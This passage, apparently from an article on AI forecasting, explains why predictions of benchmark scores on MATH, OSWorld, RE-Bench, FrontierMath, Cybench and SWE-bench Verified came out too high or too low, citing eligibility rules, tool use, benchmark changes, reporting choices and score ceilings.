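Rules about which results count can change whether a forecast looks too high or too low. The OpenAI paper behind the 69.6% score on MATH also described a method that did about 10 points better, but Steinhardt excluded it because it had used training data that the rules didn't allow. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3%, with quartiles of 70.7% and 79.5%. The official outcome was just below that range, while the excluded method's score would have been close to the top of it.

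Tool use raises the same problem. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether scores achieved with tools should count. One, who had helped collect the human scores for the test, objected that a program can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer. Others replied that a computer program using a calculator still shows what AI can do.

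A benchmark may change while a forecast is open. A July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live web pages. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven problems. For FrontierMath, participants started from OpenAI's figure for o3, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's runs, which often give lower scores.

Forecasters also have to guess which scores developers will publish. Many whose Cybench forecasts were too low thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. Others based their forecasts only on the test's difficulty and didn't use past scores.

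Forecasts can also be too high when a benchmark has a ceiling on achievable scores. Some participants predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated score for the best possible performance on all seven problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% exceeded the limit of about 84% implied by OpenAI's later audit of faulty tasks. But faulty tasks can't fully explain why the actual score was lower, because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's runs.
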